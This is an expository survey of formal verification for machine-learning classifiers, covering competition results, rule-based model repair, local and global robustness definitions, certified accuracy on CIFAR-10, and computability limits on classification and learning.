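The 94% figure is high in large part because many of the networks are small. Nearly a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The designers also chose instances that were challenging but feasible, so the instances are not a random sample of what people might want to prove.

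A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but 77 of their 200 properties remained undecided. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound than ReLU. The VGG-16 properties also vary widely in difficulty, because some cover changes to a single pixel and others cover changes to all 150,528 input values.

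Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, so each proof covers only small changes to one image. For the vision transformers, each input value can change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness level. In MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor scenes, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 properties, but a robot's camera moves much further in normal use than these properties cover.

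Proofs over wide regions exist mainly for networks with few inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, verifiers check whether a controller's safety certificate is valid for every state in a bounded space. The networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and the winning verifier settled all 12 instances, finding counterexamples for half. Another benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and a special structure. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the region into small boxes, but this becomes impossible with thousands of pixels.

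Some of the reported proofs deserve less trust than others. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is nothing to check when a tool reports only that a property holds. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties held, 77 more than the winner did. ACT may be better at these properties, but this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, because its designers had removed nearly every picture for which a search could find a counterexample. The organizers also recorded ten incorrect results for ACT on other benchmarks.

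SobolBox bases its "yes" answers on sampling, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". Two other entries, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The columns of "verified" instances therefore mix different kinds of certainty. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require a proof with every "yes", which would serve as a certificate.

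### Repairing a model one rule at a time

Kumar's study of lateral spreading applied the same approach to a different kind of model, a sum of 100 decision trees. Each tree consists of nested questions such as "is the shaking below 0.42 g?", with a number at the end of each path. The model therefore translates directly into linear real arithmetic, and a general-purpose solver can search for violations of a rule.

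Kumar tested the original model against the rule on weak shaking far from a free face, using a regular grid of 1.6 billion points. The test took 184 seconds and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations occur on almost flat ground, in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres that lies between the grid points.

To repair the model, Kumar retrained it so that deeper groundwater and greater distance from a free face could only lower the predicted risk, and stronger shaking could only raise it. The solver then proved that the model obeyed the rule about shaking, but accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%, and the model still broke the other three rules. For example, it predicted spreading at a site with groundwater at 5.014 metres, just past the 5-metre limit, because the site's closeness to a free face (11 metres) outweighed the deep groundwater.

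The constraints could not have guaranteed the groundwater rule, because they control the direction in which the prediction moves as groundwater gets deeper, while the rule caps the prediction itself. The model that came closest to full compliance adds up a separate curve for each measurement, plus terms for pairs of measurements, and Kumar constrained the direction for all four measurements. It failed only the groundwater rule, at a depth of 5.003 metres, where it predicted a probability of 50.3% and the limit was 50%.

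The original model violated the rule at all seven thresholds Kumar tried between 3 and 6 metres, so the choice of 5 metres does not explain its failure. Kumar also suggests clamping the output after the model has run. A line of ordinary code that returned "no spreading" whenever groundwater was deeper than 5 metres would ensure that the output satisfied this rule whatever the model predicted, and the proof would not depend on the trees.

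## Robustness to small changes as a substitute for correctness

Nobody can write rules like Kumar's groundwater limit for the pixels of a photograph, so researchers usually prove something else about image classifiers: that a small change to the picture does not change the answer. A model $F$ is locally robust at an input $x^*$ if

$$\forall x:\ \|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x) = F(x^*).$$

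The set of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$ is called a ball, even when it isn't round. The specification's writer must choose the centre $x^*$, the distance measure and the radius $\varepsilon$. The centre is usually a picture from a test set. The distance is often the maximum distance, which is the largest change to any single input value and makes the ball a box. Another common choice is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical radius is 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

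The choice of distance greatly affects which changes count as small. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Under the maximum distance with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, all of them may change by up to eight levels at once. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 lets a single value change by 36 levels, but a change spread evenly over the image can move each value by only 0.65 of a level.

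The robustness formula became popular because people can apply it to any classifier without knowing the right answers. It also addresses adversarial examples, a known failure in which a change to the input so slight that people may not notice it changes the model's answer. *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz, 2020) adds that nobody can meaningfully split a neural network into parts and verify the important ones separately, as programmers can with an ordinary program.

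For some networks, proving robustness takes very little computation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks built so that no layer can amplify a change. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance $d$, the list of class scores moves by at most $d$, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. So if the top score leads the next by $M$, no change smaller than $M/\sqrt{2}$ can alter the answer. With scores of 2.1 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", the proof covers any change smaller than about 0.49, and finding that limit takes a single run of the network.

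### Stable answers and right answers

Nothing in the formula connects $F(x^*)$ with the correct label. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at $x^*$, the proof guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Benchmarks usually replace $F(x^*)$ with the correct label $y$, so a model that is wrong at the centre fails. But a person has labelled only the centre, and the specification assumes that every other point in the ball should have the same label.

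The assumption that all inputs in the ball have the same correct label is false if the ball is too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A model that classifies the 3 correctly and is robust to every 20-pixel change to it must also classify the 5 as a 3.

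The same ball can leave out changes that plainly don't matter. Rotating a handwritten 1 by a few degrees moves the ends of the stroke onto pixels that were black, so some values go from 0 to nearly 1. Under the maximum distance, the rotated digit is almost as far from the original as any image can be. A proof for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ does not cover it, although it is clearly still a 1.

Seshia and colleagues suggested measuring closeness between scenes instead of pixels. Let $s$ describe a scene (where the cars and pedestrians are, for example) and let $R(s)$ be the image of it. The requirement becomes

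$$\forall s, s':\ s \approx s' \ \Rightarrow\ f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s')).$$

The MetaRoom benchmark applies the same idea to small camera movements. But this adds $R$ to the trusted base, because a proof about rendered images gives little assurance about a real camera if the rendering is poor.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that gets all such cases right is as hard as the original task. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled image per class would be enough to classify everything, since a new image would always be closest to the labelled image from its own class. Such a distance would therefore have to contain a definition of a cat, which robustness had seemed to make unnecessary.

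### Robustness at every input

A proof of local robustness covers one ball, and only a constant classifier can be robust at every input. Suppose $F$ classifies image $a$ as a cat and image $b$ as a dog, and a sequence of images leads from $a$ to $b$ in steps no longer than $\varepsilon$. Robustness at $a$ forces $F$ to classify the next image as a cat, robustness at that image forces the same label on the one after it, and so on up to $b$, which contradicts the dog label. Under the maximum distance with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, 32 steps are enough to get from any image to any other.

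The argument needs a connected input space, or at least one whose gaps are no wider than $\varepsilon$. If all inputs are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, each ball contains only its centre and every model is robust. The argument also requires the model to output labels. A model that outputs a number can satisfy "nearby inputs give outputs within 0.1 of each other" without being constant, because small differences may add up along the walk. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best method then available could prove robustness over a whole input domain only for networks of at most several thousand neurons.

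Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, rescued the idea for classifiers by adding an output ⊥, "no answer". Their definition of global robustness is

$$\forall x_1, x_2:\ \|x_1 - x_2\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x_1) = F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1) = \bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2) = \bot.$$

The walk from cat to dog now has to cross a band of ⊥ at least $\varepsilon$ wide.

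They also showed how to build such a model. Let $K_i$ bound how fast the score $y_i$ of class $i$ can change as the input moves. If class $j$ has the top score, the model computes

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\ \big[\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\big],$$

which adds to each rival's score the most it could gain on $j$ within a distance of $\varepsilon$. The model answers $j$ only if $y_j$ is larger than $y_\bot$. With scores of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and both bounds equal to 2, a radius of 0.4 gives $y_\bot = 4.6$ and the answer is "cat". A radius of 0.6 gives 5.4 and the answer is ⊥.

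Whenever this model answers, the original classifier is locally robust at that input with radius $\varepsilon$. Two inputs with different answers must therefore be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. This holds for every input, including pictures not yet taken, so nobody has to choose centres, though someone must still choose the distance and the radius. A model that always returns ⊥ satisfies the definition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. A small change can also turn an answer into ⊥, so an attacker who cannot get a wrong answer may still be able to prevent any answer.

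### How large the ball should be

The $2\varepsilon$ separation limits how large the radius can be. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart under the maximum distance. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a classifier that is robust at both a 3 and a 5 must give them the same label, because the grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within $\varepsilon$ of both. Below that limit, there is no mathematical reason to prefer one radius over another.

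Tramèr and colleagues tested how people label images inside the balls. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which other researchers had proved robustness at radii up to 0.4. At that radius, a white stroke can fade to a brightness of 0.6 while a new one appears at 0.4. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the ball for a picture of a different digit, guided by slightly rotated and shifted images from other classes. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. The table gives the share of images for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit.

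| | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | $\varepsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by program | 21% | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a proved accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under any change of up to $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On the images altered by program, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On those altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the model ignores changes that people can see, which they call excessive invariance. Training for robustness seems to cause it. On images where the program had changed the digit people saw at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five robust networks did so 8% to 27% of the time.

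Researchers still use MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ as a standard test. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a network that provably outputs the test label throughout the ball around 93.98% of the test images. If the 100 images from 2020 are typical, about 21% of balls of that size contain a picture that most people read as another digit. If so, at least about 15% of the test images are in both groups, and for each of these the proof guarantees that the network labels some picture in the ball differently from most people.

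The usual radii for colour photographs are more conservative. For CIFAR-10, the usual maximum-distance radii are 2/255 and 8/255, while Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling the images. A single radius for all images is still crude, because erasing a small object takes a much smaller change than erasing one that fills the frame. Some definitions therefore give each input its own radius.

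### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which someone has proved robustness at that radius. "Certified" here means only "proved" and does not imply a record that a separate program can check. Certified accuracy can be lower than the true share of images that are correctly labeled and robust, because robustness may be too hard to prove for some images. Accuracy under attack, the share of images for which a search finds no harmful change, can be higher than the true share because the search may miss a harmful change. As *LiST* (2026) notes, the true share lies between the two.

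The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow or very wide. One network from Melis and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 and an accuracy under attack of 68.39%. Another, with the same architecture but trained only to resist attacks, withstood them on 72.41% of the images. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so this network's certified accuracy is close to zero. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean that a network is fragile, or only that its robustness is hard to prove.

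The table gives the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from two 2026 papers, next to ordinary accuracy on unaltered images. The Euclidean results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), and the others from Melis and colleagues, who took the SortNet figures from earlier work. The table leaves out randomized smoothing, whose guarantees are probabilistic.

| Distance | $\varepsilon$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
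|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Maximum | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Euclidean | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Euclidean | 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The LipNeXt network trained on additional artificial images. Without them, the best result at 36/255 was 73.2% certified and 85.0% ordinary accuracy.

The two distances are not directly comparable. Changing every value by 2/255 amounts to a Euclidean distance of about 111/255, three times the radius at which LipNeXt reaches 81.7%. At 8/255, the best certified network mislabels 45% of unaltered photographs. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how likely alterations of that size are, which certified accuracy does not measure.

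Progress at this radius has been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several training methods and compared them across the full trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. The figures from Melis and colleagues are consistent with this. At 8/255, their new method reaches 35.84%, against 35.28% for the simple interval-based training it builds on. SortNet does better because its architecture limits how fast the scores can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of that kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this setting.

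### Specifications taken from inside the network

Proofs that cover only small changes to known images leave out nearly all real images. Geng, Le and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, 2022) measured the maximum-norm distance between MNIST images of the same digit. Even the closest pairs were well over 0.05 apart, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs at that radius around every training image would cover none of the test images.

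They replaced the ball with a region defined by the network's neurons. A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive. For each digit, they listed the neurons that were active for at least 99% of the training images of that digit, and those that were inactive for at least 99%. An input matches the digit's pattern if all the listed neurons are in the listed state. For one network and the digit 1, a verifier proved that the network labels every possible input that matches the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 (84%) of the 1,135 test images of a 1. Across all ten digits, 78% of test images match their own digit's pattern, and 24 of the 10,000 match the pattern of a wrong digit.

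The threshold for including a neuron in a digit's pattern matters. When Geng and colleagues included only neurons that behaved the same way for all training images of a digit, 1,124 of the test 1s matched the pattern for 1, but for any two digits they could construct an input that matched both patterns. When they lowered the threshold to 99% of the images, they proved that no input can match two digits' patterns at once.

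The regions are much larger than balls, but the specification now comes from the model it is supposed to check. The proof shows that inputs which activate certain neurons get the label 1, but the only evidence that those inputs look like a 1 comes from the test images. If a network had learned to treat some 7s as 1s, its pattern for 1 might include them. Retraining the network also changes what the neurons do, so the specification has to be extracted again.

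Later work has gone in two directions. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with fewer neurons, which cover more inputs. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications from existing algorithms for the same task, so the specifications can apply to more than one network and experts can check them against their own knowledge. It also reports that people still write most specifications for neural networks by hand.

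### When the radius is a measurement error

The strongest case for local robustness is measurement error with known bounds. Brau and colleagues call $\varepsilon$ a noise level and note that the theory doesn't require the changes to be intentional. Suppose a model takes a temperature and a pressure, and the sensors' makers guarantee errors of at most 0.5 degrees and 2 kilopascals. The centre is then the current reading, and the ball is a box 1 degree wide and 4 kilopascals high that is certain to contain the true values. The reading and the guarantees determine the centre, the distance and the radius, so nobody has to guess them. If the model is robust on that box, it gives the same answer for the reading as it would for the true values, so the sensors' errors have not affected the result.

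This works only if the makers' figures are hard limits. If errors follow a bell curve, no finite box is certain to contain the true values, and the guarantee becomes statistical. Even with hard limits, the model's answer could be wrong for both the measured and the true values.

A correct model can also fail a robustness test. At a given site, for example, groundwater deeper than 5 metres might rule out spreading, while shallower groundwater makes it likely. If the gauge reads 4.95 metres and may be off by 0.1 metres, the true depth could be on either side of the limit. A model that applied the rule perfectly would fail the robustness test at that reading, and the failure would correctly show that the gauge is too imprecise to settle the question.

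## Definitions that apply to any model and to the learning process

Most of the proofs described so far depend on the kind of model. The translation of ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, for example, stops working if the designer replaces ReLU with sigmoid. Crook and colleagues find it "somewhat disappointing" that such a change affects even the theory. They define verification questions for classifiers of every kind, including random forests and support vector machines, and prove that programs can answer them. Some of these questions concern the learner, such as whether one more training example could change the classifier's answer.

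Their definitions come from computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can do with real numbers and other continuous objects.

### Computing with real numbers

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so no program can read all of it. Computable analysis therefore represents a number $x$ by an endless sequence of fractions $q_0, q_1, q_2, \ldots$ with

$$|x - q_n| < 2^{-n}.$$

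A program may read as many terms as it likes, but it has to produce each part of its output after reading finitely many.

So no program can always decide whether $x = 0$. Suppose a program receives the sequence 0, 0, 0, … and answers "equal" after 50 terms. Those terms show only that $|x| < 2^{-49}$. The number $2^{-60}$ also has a sequence that begins with 50 zeros, so the program would incorrectly answer "equal" for that number.

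Inequality is easier to check than equality. If $x$ is not 0, some term $q_n$ is further than $2^{-n}$ from 0, and finding that term proves that $x \ne 0$. A property like this is semidecidable, meaning a program can confirm it whenever it holds but may run forever when it does not.

For the same reason, every computable function is continuous. A function that jumps at 0 is not computable, because a program given 0 would have to output a value before it could rule out numbers on the other side of 0.

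### Why a classifier must sometimes give no answer

This is awkward for classifiers, which must jump from one label to another. A program that labels every point of an interval must give them all the same label. Suppose instead that a program labels every number from 0 to 1 as "cat" or "dog", with "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 1. Cut the interval in half, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. The halves close in on a point $p$ with numbers of both labels arbitrarily close to it. But the program labels $p$ after reading finitely many terms, so it gives the same label to every number close enough to $p$, which is a contradiction.

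Crook and colleagues avoid this by letting the program fail to answer. They define a classifier as a continuous function

$$f : X \to \{0, 1, \ldots, k-1, \bot\},$$

where $X$ is the space of inputs, the numbers are labels (they call them colours), and ⊥ means that the program runs forever. The model of Leino and colleagues also has an output ⊥, but it calculates that output and returns it. Someone waiting for Crook and colleagues' classifier can never be sure that the answer is ⊥, because it might still be about to produce a colour.

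A support vector machine, in its simplest form, separates two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. As a classifier in this sense, it gives a different colour on each side of the line and ⊥ on the line, because no program can confirm that a point lies exactly on it. A neural network can give a colour when its score for that colour exceeds a threshold of at least 0.5, and ⊥ when no score does.

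In an earlier version of the paper, Crook and colleagues imagine someone damaging a picture of a cat step by step. If "no answer" were a class like the others, there would be an exact point at which the picture stopped showing a cat.

Ordinary software works with rounded numbers and can test whether two of them are equal, so it doesn't have to run forever. Crook and colleagues suggest that such software could track its rounding errors and use ⊥ to mean that the errors are too large to classify the input.

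### Four questions about a region

The table lists their four basic questions about a classifier $f$ and a set of inputs $A$. An answer of 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". If neither condition holds, the procedure never returns an answer.

| Question | Answers 1 if | Answers 0 if |
|---|---|---|
| existsValue($n, A, f$) | some point in $A$ gets colour $n$ | (never) |
| forallValue($n, A, f$) | every point in $A$ gets colour $n$ | (never) |
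| fixedValue($n, A, f$) | every point in $A$ gets colour $n$ | some point in $A$ gets a different colour |
| constantValue($A, f$) | all points in $A$ get the same colour | two points in $A$ get different colours |

Crook and colleagues illustrate fixedValue with a program that trades a stock. Its colours are "buy" and "sell", and ⊥ means it holds its current position. Let $A$ contain very favourable values of the market indicators, and let $n$ be "buy". An answer of 1 proves that the program always buys in these conditions, and 0 proves that it sometimes sells, which would be a clear mistake. If the program sometimes holds and never sells, fixedValue gives no answer.

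The example for existsValue is a system that detects attacks on a computer network. If $A$ contains the data that indicate an attack and $n$ is "no attack", an answer of 1 means the system misses at least one attack. But somebody has to describe $A$ first, and describing it precisely would already solve most of the detection problem.

If $A$ is compact, a verifier needs only finitely many runs of $f$ to prove that every point in $A$ gets colour $n$, even when $A$ contains infinitely many points. Suppose $f$ gives colour 0 to every number from 0 to 1, including both ends. At each number, the program answers after finitely many terms, so it gives the same answer on a small interval around that number. The Heine–Borel theorem guarantees that finitely many of these intervals cover the whole range. A verifier can search for such a finite collection, and finding one completes the proof.

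The search relies on compactness, which a box has if it includes its edges. Without them, the search can fail. For example, a classifier that gives colour 0 below 1 and colour 1 above it gives colour 0 to every number strictly between 0 and 1. But the small intervals shrink as they approach 1, and no finite number of them covers the range.

To check whether some point in $A$ gets colour $n$, the verifier instead needs a supply of points to try. Roughly, a set is overt if a program can list points in it that come arbitrarily close to every point of the set. The verifier runs $f$ on all the listed points, a few steps at a time, so that a run that never ends doesn't block the others. If some point of $A$ has colour $n$, so do all the points near it, and the list contains one of those.

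In ordinary mathematics every set is overt, so overtness concerns the information the verifier has. For example, if $A$ is the set of solutions to an equation, a verifier may be able to rule out points that are not solutions without being able to produce a solution.

The verifier computes fixedValue and constantValue by running both kinds of search in parallel, so $A$ has to be both compact and overt. Finite sets are both, and for them the verifier can answer all four questions by testing each element.

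forallValue is sound and complete in the sense used earlier, since it answers "yes" exactly when every point gets colour $n$. But it never returns "unknown", so a user who has waited a week cannot tell whether the property fails or the proof needs more time.

### How far an answer extends

Crook and colleagues treat local robustness as a special case of constantValue, in which the region is a ball around an input $x$. For a radius $r$ and a distance $d$, they define

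$$\text{locallyConstant}(x, r, f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all } y \text{ with } d(x,y) \le r \text{ get the same colour,} \\ 0 & \text{if two points closer than } r \text{ to } x \text{ get different colours,} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Their Theorem 1 shows that a program can compute this function if it can calculate distances and every closed ball is compact. Ordinary $n$-dimensional space meets both conditions.

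For example, let $f$ assign colour 0 to negative numbers, colour 1 to positive numbers and ⊥ to 0, and let $x = -1$.

- With $r = 0.5$, the ball runs from −1.5 to −0.5. All of it gets colour 0, so the answer is 1.
- With $r = 1.5$, the ball reaches past 0 to 0.5. It contains −1 and 0.25, which get different colours, so the answer is 0.
- With $r = 1$, the ball runs from −2 to 0. The answer cannot be 1, because $f$ gives no colour at the end point 0. It cannot be 0 either, because every point closer than 1 to $x$ is negative. The procedure runs forever.

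Crook and colleagues suggest that an autonomous vehicle could run this check on its current sensor data to decide whether to trust its classifier. The check would need a time limit, and the vehicle would have to treat the lack of an answer within that limit as a reason to distrust the classifier.

They also define a function that finds the radius instead of requiring the user to supply it. OptimalRadius($x, f$) is the largest $r$ such that everything closer than $r$ to $x$ gets the same colour, or equivalently the smallest distance at which another colour appears. In the example it is 1. A program can approximate this number from both sides by running locallyConstant on many radii in parallel. The run for 0.99 eventually returns 1 and the run for 1.01 eventually returns 0, so the optimal radius lies between them. The run for exactly 1 never ends, but the program does not need its result.

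This works only if the two descriptions give the same number. Suppose $f$ also fails to answer at −0.5. The uniformly coloured balls around −1 now stop at a radius of 0.5, but the nearest point of a different colour is still 1 away, so the lower and upper estimates never meet. Crook and colleagues restrict OptimalRadius to cases in which every thin shell around $x$ contains a coloured point. That restriction is too weak to exclude this case, because the shell containing −0.5 also contains coloured points near −1.5.

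### Questions about the learner

Crook and colleagues define a learner as a computable function that takes a finite list of labelled examples and returns a classifier. Like every computable function, a learner is continuous, so if the trained classifier gives an input a colour, moving the training examples by a small enough amount cannot change that colour. The definition is deterministic, so a training procedure that starts from random numbers fits it only if those numbers are fixed in advance.

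Crook and colleagues define doesDeviate, which returns "yes" if there is any list of distinct labelled inputs for which the classifier trained on it gives one of the inputs a colour other than its label. They do not require a learner to reproduce its training labels, because the data may contain the same input twice with different labels, and because a learner should be able to disregard labels that are probably wrong.

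Many useful learners deviate from their training labels, so a "yes" does not indicate a fault. For example, a learner that divides a line at a single point, trained on the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the labels grey, red and grey, gets at least one of them wrong wherever it puts the division. The procedure also cannot prove that a learner never deviates, because in that case it runs forever.

Adding a training example differs from moving one because continuity does not limit the effect of an addition. The function robustPoint takes an input $x$, a learner and the training data. It returns 1 if $x$ keeps its colour whichever single example is added, and 0 if some added example would change the colour. Crook and colleagues make the function computable by assuming that the whole input space is compact, so that a search through every possible addition can end. A second function does the same check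 for every point in a region.

The added example may be $x$ itself with a different label, and then it's hardly surprising if the new classifier gives $x$ that label. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, always does. It therefore fails robustPoint at every input it classifies except the training examples.

To exclude such cases, Crook and colleagues require the additional examples to be some distance away. Fix a learner, a number $N$ and a distance $\varepsilon$. The training data are

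- *dense* at $x$ if $x$ gets the same colour whichever examples someone adds, up to $N$ of them, all at least $\varepsilon$ from $x$;
- *sparse* at $x$ if two such additions, with every new example more than $\varepsilon$ from $x$, lead to different colours for $x$.

Theorem 2 establishes that a program can confirm either condition when it holds, again if the input space is compact.

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier works on the numbers from 0 to 10, with two training examples, 2 (cat) and 8 (dog), and let $\varepsilon = 2$. The input 3 is 1 away from the cat. Any permitted addition must be at least 2 away from the input, so the label of 3 cannot change and the data are dense there. The input 5.5 is 2.5 away from the dog. Adding a cat at 7.6, which is 2.1 away, would change the label from dog to cat, so the data are sparse there.

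If the data are dense at a point, they determine the answer there, but that answer can still be wrong. If someone had mislabelled the example at 2, the data would still be dense at 3, but the classifier would be wrong there, and adding any number of distant examples would not correct it.

Crook and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a support vector machine that separates grey dots from red ones in a plane. Adding a single grey dot at (18, 0) swings the separating line a long way. They then mark every point that adding a dot could put on the other side of the line, first allowing the dot to be anywhere and then only more than 5 units from that point. Some points just above (10, 0) and (20, 0) are dense but not robust, because only an additional dot near (15, 0) makes the line steep enough to affect them, and a dot there is too close to them to be allowed in the second case.

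When one example is added, a robust point is always dense, because an answer that no added example can change cannot be changed by a distant one. The paper also gets this implication backwards, stating that density implies robustness.

### The price of generality

These definitions treat the model as a function and the learner as a procedure, so they still apply if the activation function changes or a forest replaces the network. They also suit measured data, which are approximate. Crook and colleagues compare this use of computable analysis with the logical approach to piecewise linear networks, which always yields a "yes" or a "no" but requires a formula that defines the data exactly. Computable analysis needs no such formula, but its procedures may run forever in borderline cases.

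The theorems do not bound how long the other cases take. Crook and colleagues make no claims about complexity and do not intend their procedures to be implemented. They expect useful tools to exploit the details of each kind of model, as the solvers in the verification competition do. Computing robustPoint by brute force for 28-by-28 greyscale digits would require retraining the model for each of $10 \times 256^{784}$ possible additional examples, a number with 1,890 digits.

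The theory covers only classifiers trained once on labelled examples, although Crook and colleagues consider it easy to extend. The user must also supply the region, the distance, and the values of $N$ and $\varepsilon$, which are the hardest parts of a specification.

Useless models can again pass some of these checks. A learner that ignores its data and calls everything a cat is robust at every point, and any training data are dense everywhere for it. doesDeviate exposes this learner, because a single training example labelled "dog" makes it deviate. A learner whose classifiers never return an answer does not deviate, but robustPoint will never confirm that it is robust. Developers would therefore learn more by asking several of these questions than by relying on one.

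### Tasks that no program can perform

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) use similar mathematics to reach seemingly opposite conclusions. They prove that several tasks are uncomputable and warn that strict technical demands for trustworthy AI may be impossible to meet.

One such task is exact classification, where every point of a region has a true class and the program must always return it. If the region is connected, like an interval or a box, no program can do this unless all the points belong to the same class. This follows from the halving argument above, which applies to every kind of program, not only to neural networks. Adding a class for "none of these" does not help, because that class has borders too.

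A gap between the classes helps. If the only admissible inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 in one class and numbers between 2 and 3 in another, a program can classify each input by comparing it with 1.5.

Another task is for a program to recognize its own errors. Let $f$ be the true function and $\hat f$ a program that approximates it. We want a second program that decides, for every input, whether $\hat f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. Boche and colleagues prove that, on a connected region, such a program exists for some $\hat f$ only if another program could approximate $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere. In that case, there would be little need for warnings. They conclude that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed to ask for human help whenever computability limits its performance.

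An example adapted from theirs suggests how small the uncomputable part can be. Let $f(x)$ be −1 below 0 and 1 from 0 upwards, let $\hat f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan x$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A program can confirm that the approximation is good enough when $x$ is above 1 or below −1, and that it is too far off when $x$ is strictly between −1 and 1. The only inputs on which neither check finishes are −1 and 1.

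Other functions may cause much more trouble, and Boche and colleagues say it is unclear how much non-computability limits performance in practice. For a car that has to recognize pedestrians, a more basic obstacle is that nobody can write down $f$.

Their third result, about training, is that no computable learner can always recover a neural network exactly from the data that network produces, even if the arrangement of its layers is known. Two networks can compute almost the same function even though all weights that compute the first function are very far from all weights that compute the second. The two networks then produce almost the same data on any given set of inputs. A computable learner is continuous, so it returns almost the same weights for both, and those weights must be far from correct for at least one of them.

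Boche and colleagues prove that for any learner and any finite set of inputs chosen in advance, there is a network that the learner fails to recover. Their theorem is stated to also cover inputs chosen afterwards to suit the network, but their proof compares two networks on the same inputs, so it does not support this stronger version.

Approximate training avoids this problem. A program can try every network with fractions as weights, one after another, until one fits the training data to within any given error. This is far too slow to use, but it shows that the problem comes from requiring exactness.

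It does not apply to digital photographs either, since there are finitely many of them at a given size. A program could in principle contain a table of the right answers, although for the 28-by-28 images that table would need $256^{784}$ rows. If the original problem is continuous, however, rounding may change the answer, and no program can tell in every case whether it has. With the function $f$ above, for example, rounding −0.3 to the nearest whole number gives 0 and changes the label from −1 to 1.

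Boche and colleagues explain that their results are compatible with those of Crook and colleagues. Crook and colleagues ask what a verifier can prove about a classifier that a program can compute, while Boche and colleagues start with the true classes and ask whether any program can reproduce them.

The classifier from the earlier example, which gives colour 0 to negative numbers and colour 1 to positive numbers, shows how both can be right. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives colour 0 everywhere from −1.5 to −0.5. If the true class of the point 0 is 1, no program can return the true class at every point from −1 to 1. The classifier returns the true class everywhere in that range except at 0, where it gives no answer. The verifier's proof describes only what the classifier does, so it would hold whatever the true classes were.

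### Learners that must always answer

*On Computable Learning of Continuous Features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) handles the same obstacle without using ⊥. Its learners must label every input, so the paper restricts the inputs instead. In one example, the true rule labels a number 1 if it lies above an unknown cutoff and 0 otherwise. The textbook learner puts the cutoff at the largest training example labelled 0, but then no program can label that number if it turns up again, because the program would have to recognize that the input equals the cutoff.

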